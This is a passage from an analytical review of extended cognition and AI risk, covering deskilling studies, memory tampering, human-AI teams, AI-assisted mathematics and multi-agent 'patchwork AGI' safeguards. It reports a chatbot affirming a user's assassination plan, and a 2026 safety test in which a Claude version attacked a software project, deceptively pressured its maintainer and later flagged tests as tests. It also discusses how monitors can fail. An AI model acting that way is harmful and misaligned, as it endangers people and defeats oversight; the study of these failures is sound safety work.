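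The review describes an experiment in which high-school students learned a new mathematical concept. Some practised without AI, some had an AI tool that would solve the problems for them, and others had an AI tutor that probed their knowledge without giving answers. Students with the problem-solving tool did better than the unaided group during practice but worse on a later test without AI. Students with the tutor did no worse than the unaided group on that test.

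The best-known evidence about experienced workers comes from a 2025 study of 19 doctors who perform colonoscopies. Before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards they found them in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without the tool, a drop of about a fifth. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that the study was observational and that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. It adds that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths also did not fall significantly, although one would expect them to if the doctors had lost skill.

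Research on older technology gives some reason for optimism about relying on AI. Two reviews, one of 79 classroom studies and the other of 54, found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Another review, covering 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults, found less cognitive impairment among those who used technology, though cognitively healthy people may simply find technology easier to use. Calculators may also be a misleading comparison for AI. *The extended hollowed mind* argues that a calculator takes over a procedure, whereas a language model can take over combining evidence into an argument.

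In aviation, automation has left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. If AI has the same effect elsewhere, people will lose the skills they need most when the AI goes wrong.

### Evidence that people accept too much

A 2025 survey asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 times they had used generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. But these were self-reports, and it is reasonable to check a tool less if it is reliable. In another 2025 study, of 666 people, those aged 17 to 25 relied more on AI than those over 46 and scored about 45 per cent lower on critical thinking. Age itself could explain both differences.

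Experiments give firmer evidence that AI makes learning more passive. Frankel describes one in which 1,100 volunteers researched how to plant a vegetable garden, using either a web search or ChatGPT, and then wrote a short essay of advice. Those who used ChatGPT tended to write less and include fewer facts. In another study, of 54 people writing essays, 83 per cent of those who used a language model could not accurately quote what they had just written. Critics have since reported problems with that study's analysis.

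None of these studies measured how often people accept a wrong answer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* considers automatic endorsement the main way teams of people and AI fail. It draws on a review of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two would have alone. However, most of the experiments used simple systems from before modern language models, and a team can also do badly because people reject good advice.

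### A word slipped into the list

Clark and Chalmers declined to say what Otto believes if someone tampers with his notebook. *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) studied what people do in that situation. Students at the University of Waterloo heard a list of about 20 words and typed them into a computer file. They then counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds without seeing the file, and got it back to help them report the words. The first three rounds were normal, but in the fourth the researchers secretly added an unrelated word to the file.

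All 72 students in the first experiment wrote down the added word, but 19 of them said they had no confidence that they had heard it, so writing it down shows little by itself. Students who had the word added in the middle of the list were 79 per cent confident on average that they had heard it. Only 28 per cent of these students picked out the right word when told that the researchers might have added one.

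In the third experiment, 120 students judged words one at a time. With their files available, they said they had heard the added word in about 78 per cent of cases, compared with 98 per cent for words they had actually heard. Later, without their files, they said they had heard completely new words in about 4 per cent of cases. So students rarely accepted a false word unless it was in their own file.

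In the later test, the students still said they had heard the added word almost half the time, compared with 70 per cent for the real words. Some of this was probably mere familiarity, since they also wrongly placed 35 per cent of the words from the previous list. But many of them had formed a false memory of the added word, which even Adams and Aizawa would count as part of the mind.

Nothing important depended on the students' answers, and people with more at stake might be more suspicious. But the students had typed the list less than a minute earlier, whereas people often return to their notes after months.

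### Delusions built up with a chatbot

A false belief can also start with the user. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a Sith assassin, a kind of villain from *Star Wars*, and had spent weeks discussing his plan with Sarai, his companion chatbot on the Replika app. Sarai replied that the plan was wise and that he was well trained. A psychiatric assessment after his arrest found that he had psychosis.

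In Osler's analysis, Sarai stored Chail's plan and helped him develop it, as a notebook might, but it also seemed to confirm his view of the world, as a friend might. People often rely on others to check what is real, for example by asking whether anyone else can hear a ringing noise. Osler calls the result a distributed delusion, although it centres on one person and so is closer to extended cognition in Hutchins's terms.

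People with delusions often do not act on them, and Osler speculates that the chatbot's approval helped turn Chail's belief into action. A single case can't establish that, since he might have gone to Windsor anyway. Osler also doubts that better fact-checking would solve the problem, because a chatbot knows little about a user's life beyond what the user tells it. If a user asks how to recover an inheritance that their mother has hidden in a Swiss vault, the chatbot may accept the story and recommend a lawyer.

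### From one person to a whole society

If every accountant forgot how to audit, the cost would be enormous, but people could learn again. For reliance on AI to contribute to an existential catastrophe, it would probably have to stop people from noticing or correcting some other danger, such as a misaligned AI system. Getting from individual dependence to that point takes several further steps:

| Step | Evidence |
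|---|---|
| Most people in important roles rely on AI for their judgements | Widespread use, which is not the same as dependence |
| Their unaided judgement gets worse | Experiments with students; a disputed study of doctors |
| They stop noticing errors and tampering | Strong for altered notes; indirect for AI answers |
| They all miss the same errors, because they use the same few systems | Likely where they share a system, but the extent is uncertain |
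| Specialists, regulators and other AI systems miss them too | None from the studies above |
| The harm becomes permanent before people can recover | None from the studies above |

The evidence for the first step shows how widely people use AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that 39.4 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, and that 21 per cent of American workers did some of their work with AI by late 2025.

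The second and third steps could be hard to see from ordinary results. Suppose an AI system makes a dangerous mistake in 5 of every 1,000 cases, and its users catch 60 per cent of them, so 2 get through. If the users lose skill and catch only 20 per cent, 4 get through. Now suppose a new version makes only 1 dangerous mistake in 1,000 cases. Even if the users catch nothing, only 1 gets through, fewer than at the start, so everyone seems safer. But these users would also miss a new kind of mistake, or one that a misaligned system makes on purpose.

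The fourth step matters most when the tool changes gradually. If every assistant stopped working, people would notice immediately and could start to recover. If the assistants' answers changed slowly, people might check their views against their neighbours' and find that they agreed, because their neighbours' assistants had changed in the same way.

The last two steps are the weakest part of the case. In an online discussion of Go, Vazquez Nunez points out that people used to delegate mostly to other people. A patient who relies on a doctor can know very little medicine because the doctor still knows it. If doctors come to rely on AI in the same way, there might no longer be any human who does. But a society that anticipated this could keep some people in practice, as Go tournaments do by making players choose their own moves. Whether humans could still lose influence across a whole society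 depends on institutions as well as individual skill.

### What the idea of extension adds

Many of the students at Waterloo took the added word for something they had heard, so nothing prompted them to check it. This differs from over-reliance in the ordinary sense, which suggests trusting a source too much, because the students did not decide to trust a new source. Extended cognition draws attention to this kind of failure, although psychologists who study false memories could have found it without it.

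It also suggests a different safety test. Hernández-Orallo and Vold recommend certifying an extender by both how it performs in use and what happens to its users when it changes or stops working. A hospital could ask doctors to read some scans without the AI every month. It could also plant errors in the AI's reports on old scans to see which doctors notice. Someone who thinks the AI is only a tool could run the same tests, but testing the AI alone would not show what skills its users had lost.

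The idea is least helpful with AI systems that may have goals of their own. If an attacker or a misaligned system may have altered an assistant's answers, investigators have to treat the assistant as a separate source and check its answers against records it could not have changed.

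## Joining human aims to AI abilities

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. But a person could supply some of these. If someone makes the plans and works out how to gain and keep power, the AI system needs only advanced capability for the two together to have all three properties.

### A paperclip maximiser with a person in charge

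In the best-known story about misaligned AI, someone builds a system to make as many paperclips as possible. The system plans ahead, understands power, and turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people. In a modified version, the system is just as good at its work but has no strategy of its own. A person who wants power writes step-by-step plans for it, makes any decision that needs strategic judgement, and hides the work from anyone who might interfere. As their power grows, they use the system more widely, until everyone else has permanently lost power or died.

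An intelligence agency might do something similar with a system that excels at hacking and persuasion. Its officers would decide when to act and when to hide, and the system would carry out the operations. The people who used Stuxnet to sabotage Iranian nuclear centrifuges had spent years planning, though the software itself had no goals or plans.

Supporters of this argument expected AI to become highly capable well before it could plan as an agent, so that a catastrophe directed by people might come first. That prediction now looks wrong, since the strongest models already work as agents on long tasks. The danger remains, because a system that plans well and obeys its user would be even more helpful to someone seeking power. Solving misalignment would not remove this danger either, because an AI that faithfully does what its user wants will also do so for a tyrant.

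One objection is that this only moves the agency from the AI to a larger system made up of the AI and the person, which still has Carlsmith's three properties. Supporters accept this but reply that the two cases differ in practice:

- **Prevention.** Laws, access controls and treaties can restrain people, whereas preventing misaligned goals is a technical problem.
- **Detection.** A person and an AI have to exchange instructions and results, which investigators may be able to observe. A misaligned AI can keep its plans to itself.
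- **Scale.** One person can direct only so many systems, and autonomous systems have no such limit.

The two dangers differ in how they can be prevented, which is a good reason to distinguish them. The other two differences shrink as AI improves. Someone who can give an agent one instruction in the evening and collect the result in the morning leaves few messages to intercept and can direct many agents at once.

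The argument also gives weaker support to the claim that humans would lose power permanently than to the claim that there would be a catastrophe. A human ruler eventually dies, and others may then regain power. To make the loss permanent, the ruler would need reliable successors, or AI systems that kept enforcing the ruler's wishes without supervision. Those systems would have to do much of the planning themselves, so the modified story would again depend on the kind of AI it was meant to do without.

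### Is this more than misuse?

The would-be ruler is misusing the AI, in the ordinary sense of the word. Calling the AI part of the ruler's mind adds nothing, because the culprit, the plan and the remedies are the same either way. Anyone worried about misuse already has a reason to compare how far people get on a dangerous task with and without the model.

"Misuse" fits less well when the person did not start with a settled harmful aim. Jaswant Singh Chail talked to a chatbot for weeks about his plan to kill the Queen, and its replies were approving. If such conversations help form an aim, it is misleading to describe the case as a bad person using a neutral tool. Extended cognition gives an investigator a reason to read the conversations from the beginning and see how the aim developed, instead of looking only for the first request that broke a rule.

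The people AI empowers don't have to be malicious to do harm, either. AI Impacts, a research group, describes an argument that people who broadly agree about what is good today might choose very different futures if they had much more power. AI could give some of them that power, and the rest of humanity might regard the result as a catastrophe. One counterargument is that people's values may turn out to be similar after enough thought. Another is that this worry applies to anything that empowers people. The second is a fair reply to the claim that AI is uniquely dangerous, but it doesn't make the danger any smaller. The worry is about who has power, so we can understand it without deciding whether their AI is part of their minds.

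### Could people with tools keep up?

Joining people to AI could make a tyrant more powerful, but it might also help everyone else defend themselves against independent AI systems. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace argues that an AI agent should be compared with people who have the latest AI tools, not with unaided people. An agent that made art would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster in late 2022, when artists could use image generators.

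Grace argues that a smaller gap between people with tools and AI agents would put less pressure on people to hand over control, so any loss of control would be slower and easier to resist. Governments could, for example, subsidise human involvement. Employers might also prefer people with tools because they could not be sure what an AI agent valued or how it would behave. Grace does not claim, however, that people with tools would win.

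Grace lists some advantages that agents might keep. It may be impossible to train a tool with the same abilities without producing an agent. An agent also has access to the final goal at every stage of a task, whereas a tool has access only to its own part. And people can use their own abilities more smoothly than tools. Someone quick at mental arithmetic will use it all day, for instance to buy cheaper groceries, while someone with a calculator won't always bother to get it out. But the few seconds it takes to get out a calculator hardly matter for a large financial decision. Grace therefore suggests that agents might be clearly better at fast-changing tasks while people with tools still do most large, important ones, such as advanced science.

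Later events have gone against that suggestion, at least in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 377 mathematical results. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Quanta magazine reported that most came from a single prompt. Distrust has not kept agents out of important work either, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

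A closer connection between people and AI would help with only one of the advantages on Grace's list, the smoothness with which people use their own abilities. It would not make the person any faster. Suppose a person has to do a tenth of the work on a project, and AI does the rest 100 times as fast as people could. The project then takes this fraction of the original time:

0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 100 = 0.109

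If a person keeps doing the part of a project that used to take a tenth of the time, and an AI does the rest 100 times faster, the whole project goes about nine times faster. It would go 100 times faster if the AI did everything. However fast the AI becomes, the project can never go more than ten times faster while the person's part takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

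### Cyborgism and the question of who steers

Cyborgism is a proposal from the time of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. Its proponents wanted to speed up research on AI safety without building autonomous research assistants, which they thought would hasten the arrival of dangerous agents. They preferred base models, which are trained only to predict how a text continues. In their view, such a model can imitate many characters and lines of thought but has no lasting preferences to direct its output, so the researcher would supply them.

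Proponents' main example is Loom, a program that shows several continuations of a text as branches of a tree. The user chooses one, cuts off others, or goes back to an earlier point and tries again. One proponent, who had used GPT-3 intensively for about six months, could eventually steer the text in any direction without writing a word. But they also got far more out of the model than they put in, and found the nature of their control mysterious.

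Proponents describe the human as the only one steering. A sympathetic reader replied that this is importantly true but needs qualifying, because the model also does some steering within each continuation. Another reader objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person still controls the cyborg they have become part of, and a proponent agreed that it was critical to find out how.

Both sides have a point. A user who chooses among 12 continuations 20 times in a row has 12²⁰ possible paths, or nearly four billion trillion, which is a great deal of control over where the text goes. But the model wrote every option, so if all 12 continuations share a mistaken assumption, the user can avoid it only by noticing it and writing something else.

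Someone deeply involved in the process may find this hard to notice. One user described feeling no barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text, much as a player stops noticing the game controller. This is close to what we would expect from extended cognition, and it left the user open to being hurt by what the generated characters said. A proponent replied that seeing many continuations at once helps, because it makes each one look arbitrary.

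Another problem with cyborgism, which its own proponents raise, is that it can lead researchers to make models more like agents. Engineers can make a missile more accurate by improving its shape and the aiming system on the ground, but adding an onboard computer that corrects its course works better still. Similarly, once a program has recorded thousands of a researcher's choices, the researcher may be tempted to save time by training a model to make those choices itself. Developers have since trained models to act as agents on a large scale, so anyone who wants AI without goals of its own now has to give up much of what the best systems can do.

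### For and against merging

Some people would go further and join human and AI goals together. *Unionists vs. Separatists* (soycarts, 2025) calls them "unionists" and contrasts them with "separatists", who want to isolate and protect human objectives from AI. One argument for union is that constraints on a separate, more capable AI will eventually fail, so it is safer to have an AI that shares our interests because it is part of us.

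Supporters have proposed conditions for a successful merger. One is that control should pass easily between the person and the AI, as it passes between deliberate decisions and muscle memory when someone drives to work. Another is that every part should serve the survival and welfare of the whole. But an AI that met this second condition would already be aligned with the person, so the condition describes a good merger without explaining how to achieve one.

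In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander argues against expecting humans to merge with AI. Surgeons could implant swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wants this. A calculator in the brain would be little better than one in the hand, and a real merger with AI might require so much rewiring that it would be unclear in what sense the brain still belonged to the same person.

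Alexander says that humans have never merged with their tools. Clark would dispute this, because on the extended view Otto has merged with his notebook without any surgery. But that objection doesn't affect Alexander's other argument, which is about performance. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects the same to happen in other fields before a full merger becomes possible.

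### How well do people and AI work together?

Chess is a single game with a clear winner, so it may be a poor guide to other work. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on other tasks. They call it augmentation when a person and an AI together do better than the person would alone, and synergy when the team does better than either would alone. A team can therefore show augmentation even if the AI would do just as well or better by itself.

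The review of 106 experiments mentioned earlier, published in 2024, found augmentation but, on average, no synergy, mostly with older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the exercise with experiments on generative AI, drawing on 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier ones. The results below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores normally vary:

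| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of teams with people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Teams compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Teams compared with the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the 2026 figures mean that an average human-AI team does better than about 70 per cent of people working alone. But the team would beat the person or the AI alone, whichever is better, only about 36 per cent of the time, if the better one's score varies in the same way.

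The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and results varied widely. AI agents also did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for the new review, and its authors checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the results of two largely separate sets of experiments are in the same direction.

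A person who reviews an AI's answers may improve the results at first but worsen them once the AI gets better, even if the person reviews as well as before. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects 40 of the 100 wrong answers. The reviewer improves the result only if they spoil fewer than 40 of the 900 right answers, or about 4.4 per cent. Now suppose the AI improves and gets 990 cases right. If the reviewer again corrects 40 per cent of the errors, that is only four, so they must spoil fewer than four of the 990 right answers, or about 0.4 per cent, to improve the result.

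*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) emphasises a finding from the 2024 review that is consistent with this. Teams gained more when the person was better than the AI to begin with. When the AI was better, human involvement often reduced performance.

Some findings are more hopeful. In the 2026 review, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments could explain the difference. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the data from the 2024 review and found that teams may do better when people both learn how their decisions turned out and see the AI's explanations. People could then learn when to trust or overrule the AI.

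These experiments measured outcomes such as accuracy, speed and creative quality. They do not show whether a person would catch an AI that was deliberately doing harm. A human check might therefore be worth keeping even if it made the average result slightly worse, as long as it prevented rare disasters. But anyone who kept the check would then get worse average results than a competitor who dropped it.

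### Proving the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. This is the most impressive example so far of a person and an AI working together.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of what each contributed at different stages. Two ideas already worked together in a simplified setting, and Alpöge guided the work towards combining them in a similar way for the real problem. Later, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". One step needed a long chain of a certain mathematical construction, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be, which Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians. Alpöge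 had little mastery of some of the later mathematics, and announced the proof before understanding all of it.

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) concludes in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have done this alone, and stresses that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the process throughout. An earlier attempt gives his conclusion some support. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude had been unable to prove the hypothesis when asked, though it did improve a related result.

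But comparing the two attempts is unfair. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, with a result that OpenAI had just announced, and ends with the proof on 16 November. Claude did not have OpenAI's result in August. Nobody has reported giving Claude the same starting point, time and computing power without Alpöge, so we don't know how much the guidance mattered. It evidently mattered a good deal at the beginning, and Alpöge's description suggests it mattered less towards the end.

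How mathematicians checked the proof matters at least as much for control as who found it. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes an independent check of all 175,187 files, which included a second checking program written separately from Lean's own. The check found no errors. People still had to confirm that the statement in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis, but the statement is short enough to read.

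So Alpöge could rely on work beyond his own understanding without having to trust Claude. The checking programs would have rejected a false step whether Claude made it by mistake or on purpose. Marcus points out that such formal checking is hard outside mathematics. If an AI proposes an economic policy or a military strategy that its user can't fully follow, no program can certify that the plan will work, let alone that it serves the user's interests. In those fields, a user who can't keep up with the AI has to trust it, slow it down or do without it.

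### When the AI has aims of its own

Those who hope that extended people could compete with AI systems assume that the person supplies the aims and the AI supplies the abilities. According to the standard argument for existential risk, we cannot count on this. Connecting a misaligned system more closely to a person does not change its goals, and may give it more chances to influence the person's decisions.

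Extension is therefore most promising for AI systems that have no goals of their own, where it is least needed as a defence against misalignment. Users of such systems still face the dangers of error, dependence and misuse, but not the danger that part of their own thinking pursues goals that conflict with theirs. If a system might have its own goals, someone has to find out whether it does before anyone treats it as part of a person's mind.

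It is hard to join human aims to an AI's abilities by talking to it. For example, in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a version of Claude tried to attack a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute describes replaying the scenario and telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not make attacks less frequent, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

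The test shows that a model's answers about right and wrong can be a poor guide to its behaviour. A user who thought of the model as an extension of their own judgement might have asked it whether the attack was acceptable, heard the right answer, and let it continue. The test does not show that the model wanted power or had a lasting plan of its own, and it ran with some safeguards switched off. Newer versions of Claude attacked less often in the replays. Their output also described the situation as a test more often, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

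## Is dangerous intelligence individual or collective?

Some critics think the source of human power undermines the fear of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking. They argue that humans dominate the planet because of the culture, tools and institutions that a great many people have built up, and that one brain achieves little by itself. Someone lost in a forest has the same kind of brain as someone in a city, but far less power, because the person in the city can ring a doctor, borrow money or look up how to build a boat. These critics conclude that one very clever machine would not necessarily dominate anyone.

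### Where human power comes from

Katja Grace's 2022 essay on counterarguments to AI risk contrasts a genius in the Stone Age with an average American today. The genius may struggle all day to get water, while the American can order drinks from overseas. The American benefits from discoveries that other people made and passed on, and from ways of cooperating that did not exist in the Stone Age. Grace concludes that the intelligence of one human would not by itself give an AI system the power of humanity. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) marks this contrast by calling an individual's mental capacity "intelligence" and the wider ability to solve problems, for example with technology, "techne".

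In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet used a similar argument against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, until the result far surpasses humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Chollet at length in order to answer him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet's argument runs roughly as follows:

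1. Intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture. Children who grow up without human company do not acquire language.
2. Most human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, computers and institutions.
3. People with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional power, so brains are not what limits us now.
4. It takes a whole civilisation to build an AI that surpasses humans, and that AI will be no more able than one person to build its successor alone.

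Chollet therefore expected AI to improve steadily, at the pace of civilisation. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) agree that intelligence is social but expect a much more dramatic change. They argue that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social unit rather than better individual brains. Language let people build on knowledge that none of them could have worked out alone, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan for longer than any member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, much as a bearing taker on the *Palau* need not know where the ship is. Evans and his colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with trillions of AI agents in shifting groups, and compare its growth to a city's.

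This historical pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody could enlarge a human brain, speed it up or copy what it had learned, so organising better was the only quick way for people to become more capable. AI developers can improve an individual system and also organise many copies of it.

### AI systems inherit the same culture

The sceptical argument is strongest against an AI that starts from nothing. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which Evans and colleagues themselves describe as the accumulated output of human social life. Because this is far more text than any person could read, a modern AI system resembles Grace's American more than the Stone Age genius.

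Yudkowsky's main example is the game of Go. Human players learn from older masters and a large record of past games, and nobody could become a champion by working out the strategy alone. AlphaGo also started from that record. Less than two years later, its successor AlphaGo Zero learned in three days to play far better than any human, using only games against itself. This shows that an AI can sometimes do without the knowledge humans have accumulated. But Go has fixed rules and can be played entirely on a computer, so the example is a better guide to mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many of the answers, than to biology, where researchers have to wait for cells to grow.

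Chollet's point about IQ is weaker. Einstein's brain was about the same size and speed as everyone else's, so we can learn little about a mind that runs a thousand times faster from the modest advantages of very clever people. Yudkowsky grants that other things would hold such a mind back. He suggests that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but still had to wait for their computers, progress might be only 50 times faster. That figure is a guess, but it illustrates how a system could be held back a great deal and still be much too fast for us. A sceptic therefore has to show that bottlenecks would be severe enough to prevent this, not just that they exist.

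AI systems can also share what they learn more easily than people can. Every doctor has to learn medicine from the beginning, but a developer can copy a trained AI system along with everything it has learned on the job. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) estimates that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and faster chips, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 10 billion in ten years. Someone who can run one copy of an AI system today could then run 10 billion, which is more than the number of people alive. The trend may not last, and larger models would use up some of the gain.

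Genewein and colleagues also distinguish three ways in which AI could improve itself. It could write better code and design better chips; it could produce proofs, tools and data for later systems to learn from; and many systems could specialise and divide up the work. Chollet's own account is that civilisation advances in the last two ways, so anyone who accepts it has some reason to expect groups of AI systems to progress in the same way, and perhaps faster.

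Yudkowsky goes further and questions why Chollet talks about "individual" agents at all. He is right that if a machine pursues its goals coherently, it makes no practical difference to us whether we call it one agent or a hundred. But coherence is hard for groups. People in organisations misunderstand each other, compete and change their minds, and it matters a great deal whether groups of AI agents would do better.

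### If companies are superhuman, why are we still here?

Companies make plans, pursue profits and do things that no individual could do. Kuipers (2012) calls them artificial creatures that already take part in society as intelligent agents, and considers the risk of robots taking over very small. Grace rewrites the standard argument for AI risk with corporations in place of AI systems. The new version also seems to imply a catastrophe, so Grace suspects that the original proves too much. If organisations are already superhuman and put profits ahead of human welfare, we need an explanation of why humanity has survived them.

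Part of the explanation is that companies are superhuman in only some ways. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms, which an online reading group summarises in *Superintelligence 5*:

- Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and does best on tasks that they can split up and do at the same time.
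- Quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that is beyond humans in practice, just as humans can do work that is beyond other animals.

Companies come closest to collective superintelligence, although Bostrom reserves that term for groups much more powerful than any that exist. The educational site AISafety.info points out that a company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity.

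Yudkowsky makes a similar point about games in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. In 2010, a company could not have played Go much better than its strongest player. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once won a single game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with guidance from four strong players. Boeing, however, can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone, because they can divide up the work. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like designing an airliner, and that companies often plan less intelligently than their cleverest employee.

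*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a forum post, defends the comparison. It argues that an organisation needs only the skills that serve its goals to count as superhuman, so it doesn't have to compose music. It also has computers and can pay for AI research, so it isn't limited to what its members' brains can do. This second point is good, but it makes the post's title less reassuring. If companies become more capable by acquiring AI, we can predict less and less from their past behaviour as AI takes over their work.

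Yudkowsky also describes what restrains companies today. Most of these restraints depend on the fact that companies consist of people:

| What restrains a company | Would it restrain an organisation of AI agents? |
|---|---|
| Its staff are human and would refuse to help kill everyone | Only if the agents would refuse too, and copies of one model might all comply |
| Its managers fear prison and may gain little from the company's crimes | Only where people are still in charge |
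| Its rivals, governments and trading partners are as clever and as fast as it is | Yes, if they have comparable AI |
| It can't think faster than its staff | Hardly, since AI can run much faster than people |
| It can't redesign its employees' brains | No, since developers can retrain or replace the agents |

Competition between organisations of similar strength is the restraint most likely to survive. Yudkowsky doubts that even this would last, because an AI that improved itself quickly enough could turn a two-month lead into an enormous one. Nobody knows whether that would happen. The history of companies is good evidence that a superhuman organisation of humans need not be fatal, but the table shows that it is poor evidence about an organisation that no longer needs humans.

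### Patchwork AGI

A company's employees can each think about almost anything, but general intelligence might also arise in a group whose members lack it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any task people routinely do. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI may first appear as "patchwork AGI", in which many limited AI agents together have a general ability that none has alone.

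In their example, someone wants a report on a company's finances:

1. A coordinating agent divides up the task.
2. A search agent finds news and the company's official filings.
3. An agent that specialises in reading documents extracts the revenue and income figures.
4. An agent that can run code looks for trends in them.
5. The coordinating agent combines the results into a report.

If no available agent can do part of a task, the group can split that part further, describe it differently or have several agents attempt it together. This works only if agents can find one another and exchange work, so Tomašev and colleagues think shared communication standards may matter as much as better agents. They also expect costs to favour specialists, since few businesses will pay for the most powerful model when a cheaper one is good enough.

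People can be part of the patchwork too. An agent might hire someone to inspect a building, just as Smart's translation program sends difficult sentences to freelancers. Tomašev and colleagues would still count the group as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and people did only narrow jobs.

Such a system might arrive unnoticed. It might grow gradually, or appear suddenly when someone introduced a better program for assigning tasks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems, across many fields, that no member could solve alone. They also suggest mapping which agents communicate and looking for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. This resembles Hutchins's rule of drawing boundaries where little information crosses. On the *Palau*, that rule divided the navigation team into separate sailors with their instruments,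 so a map of messages might also miss a group that works well while exchanging little information.

The claim that a patchwork will come first has become less plausible since 2025. Tomašev and colleagues supported it by pointing out that most models could not reliably finish software tasks that take a person three hours, and the best ones now often finish tasks that take a day or more. But a group of agents that are each highly capable needs at least as much supervision as a group of limited ones, so their safeguards are still relevant. They propose four layers:

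- Market design sets the rules under which agents trade with one another. Controlled gateways separate the market from the open internet, every agent has an identity linked to a legal owner, and automatic circuit breakers halt trading when activity looks dangerous. Agents also pay for the harm they cause others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates pays a high fee, because it makes everyone's searches worse.
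- Baseline agent safety sets standards for each agent before it can enter. It has to resist attacks, stop when an authorised person tells it to, and be aligned on its own.
- Monitoring and oversight looks for dangers that emerge from the group, with trained people who have the authority to intervene.
- Regulation covers legal liability, insurance, international standards and limits on how much computing power anyone can accumulate.

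Tomašev and colleagues note that these layers reinforce each other only if they mostly fail for different reasons. If each of the four layers independently misses one dangerous event in ten, all four will miss only one event in 10,000. But some of the safeguards are AI systems, such as the judges that decide whether an agent has fulfilled a contract. If a flaw in one widely used model defeats all four layers in 1 per cent of cases, the overall failure rate is about a hundred times higher.

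Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that a market of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can see transactions but cannot easily interpret what happens inside a model. This depends on agents staying in the market. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so its owner has a reason to run it outside the market. They hope that customers will pay more for certified agents, but admit that costs and risks are often hard to estimate in advance.

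### When does adding more agents help?

Large groups are not always more productive. One participant in the reading group on *Superintelligence* counted significant discoveries and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of at least 1,000 between 1800 and 2000. The participant blamed the scientific community's inability to absorb so much work. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries.

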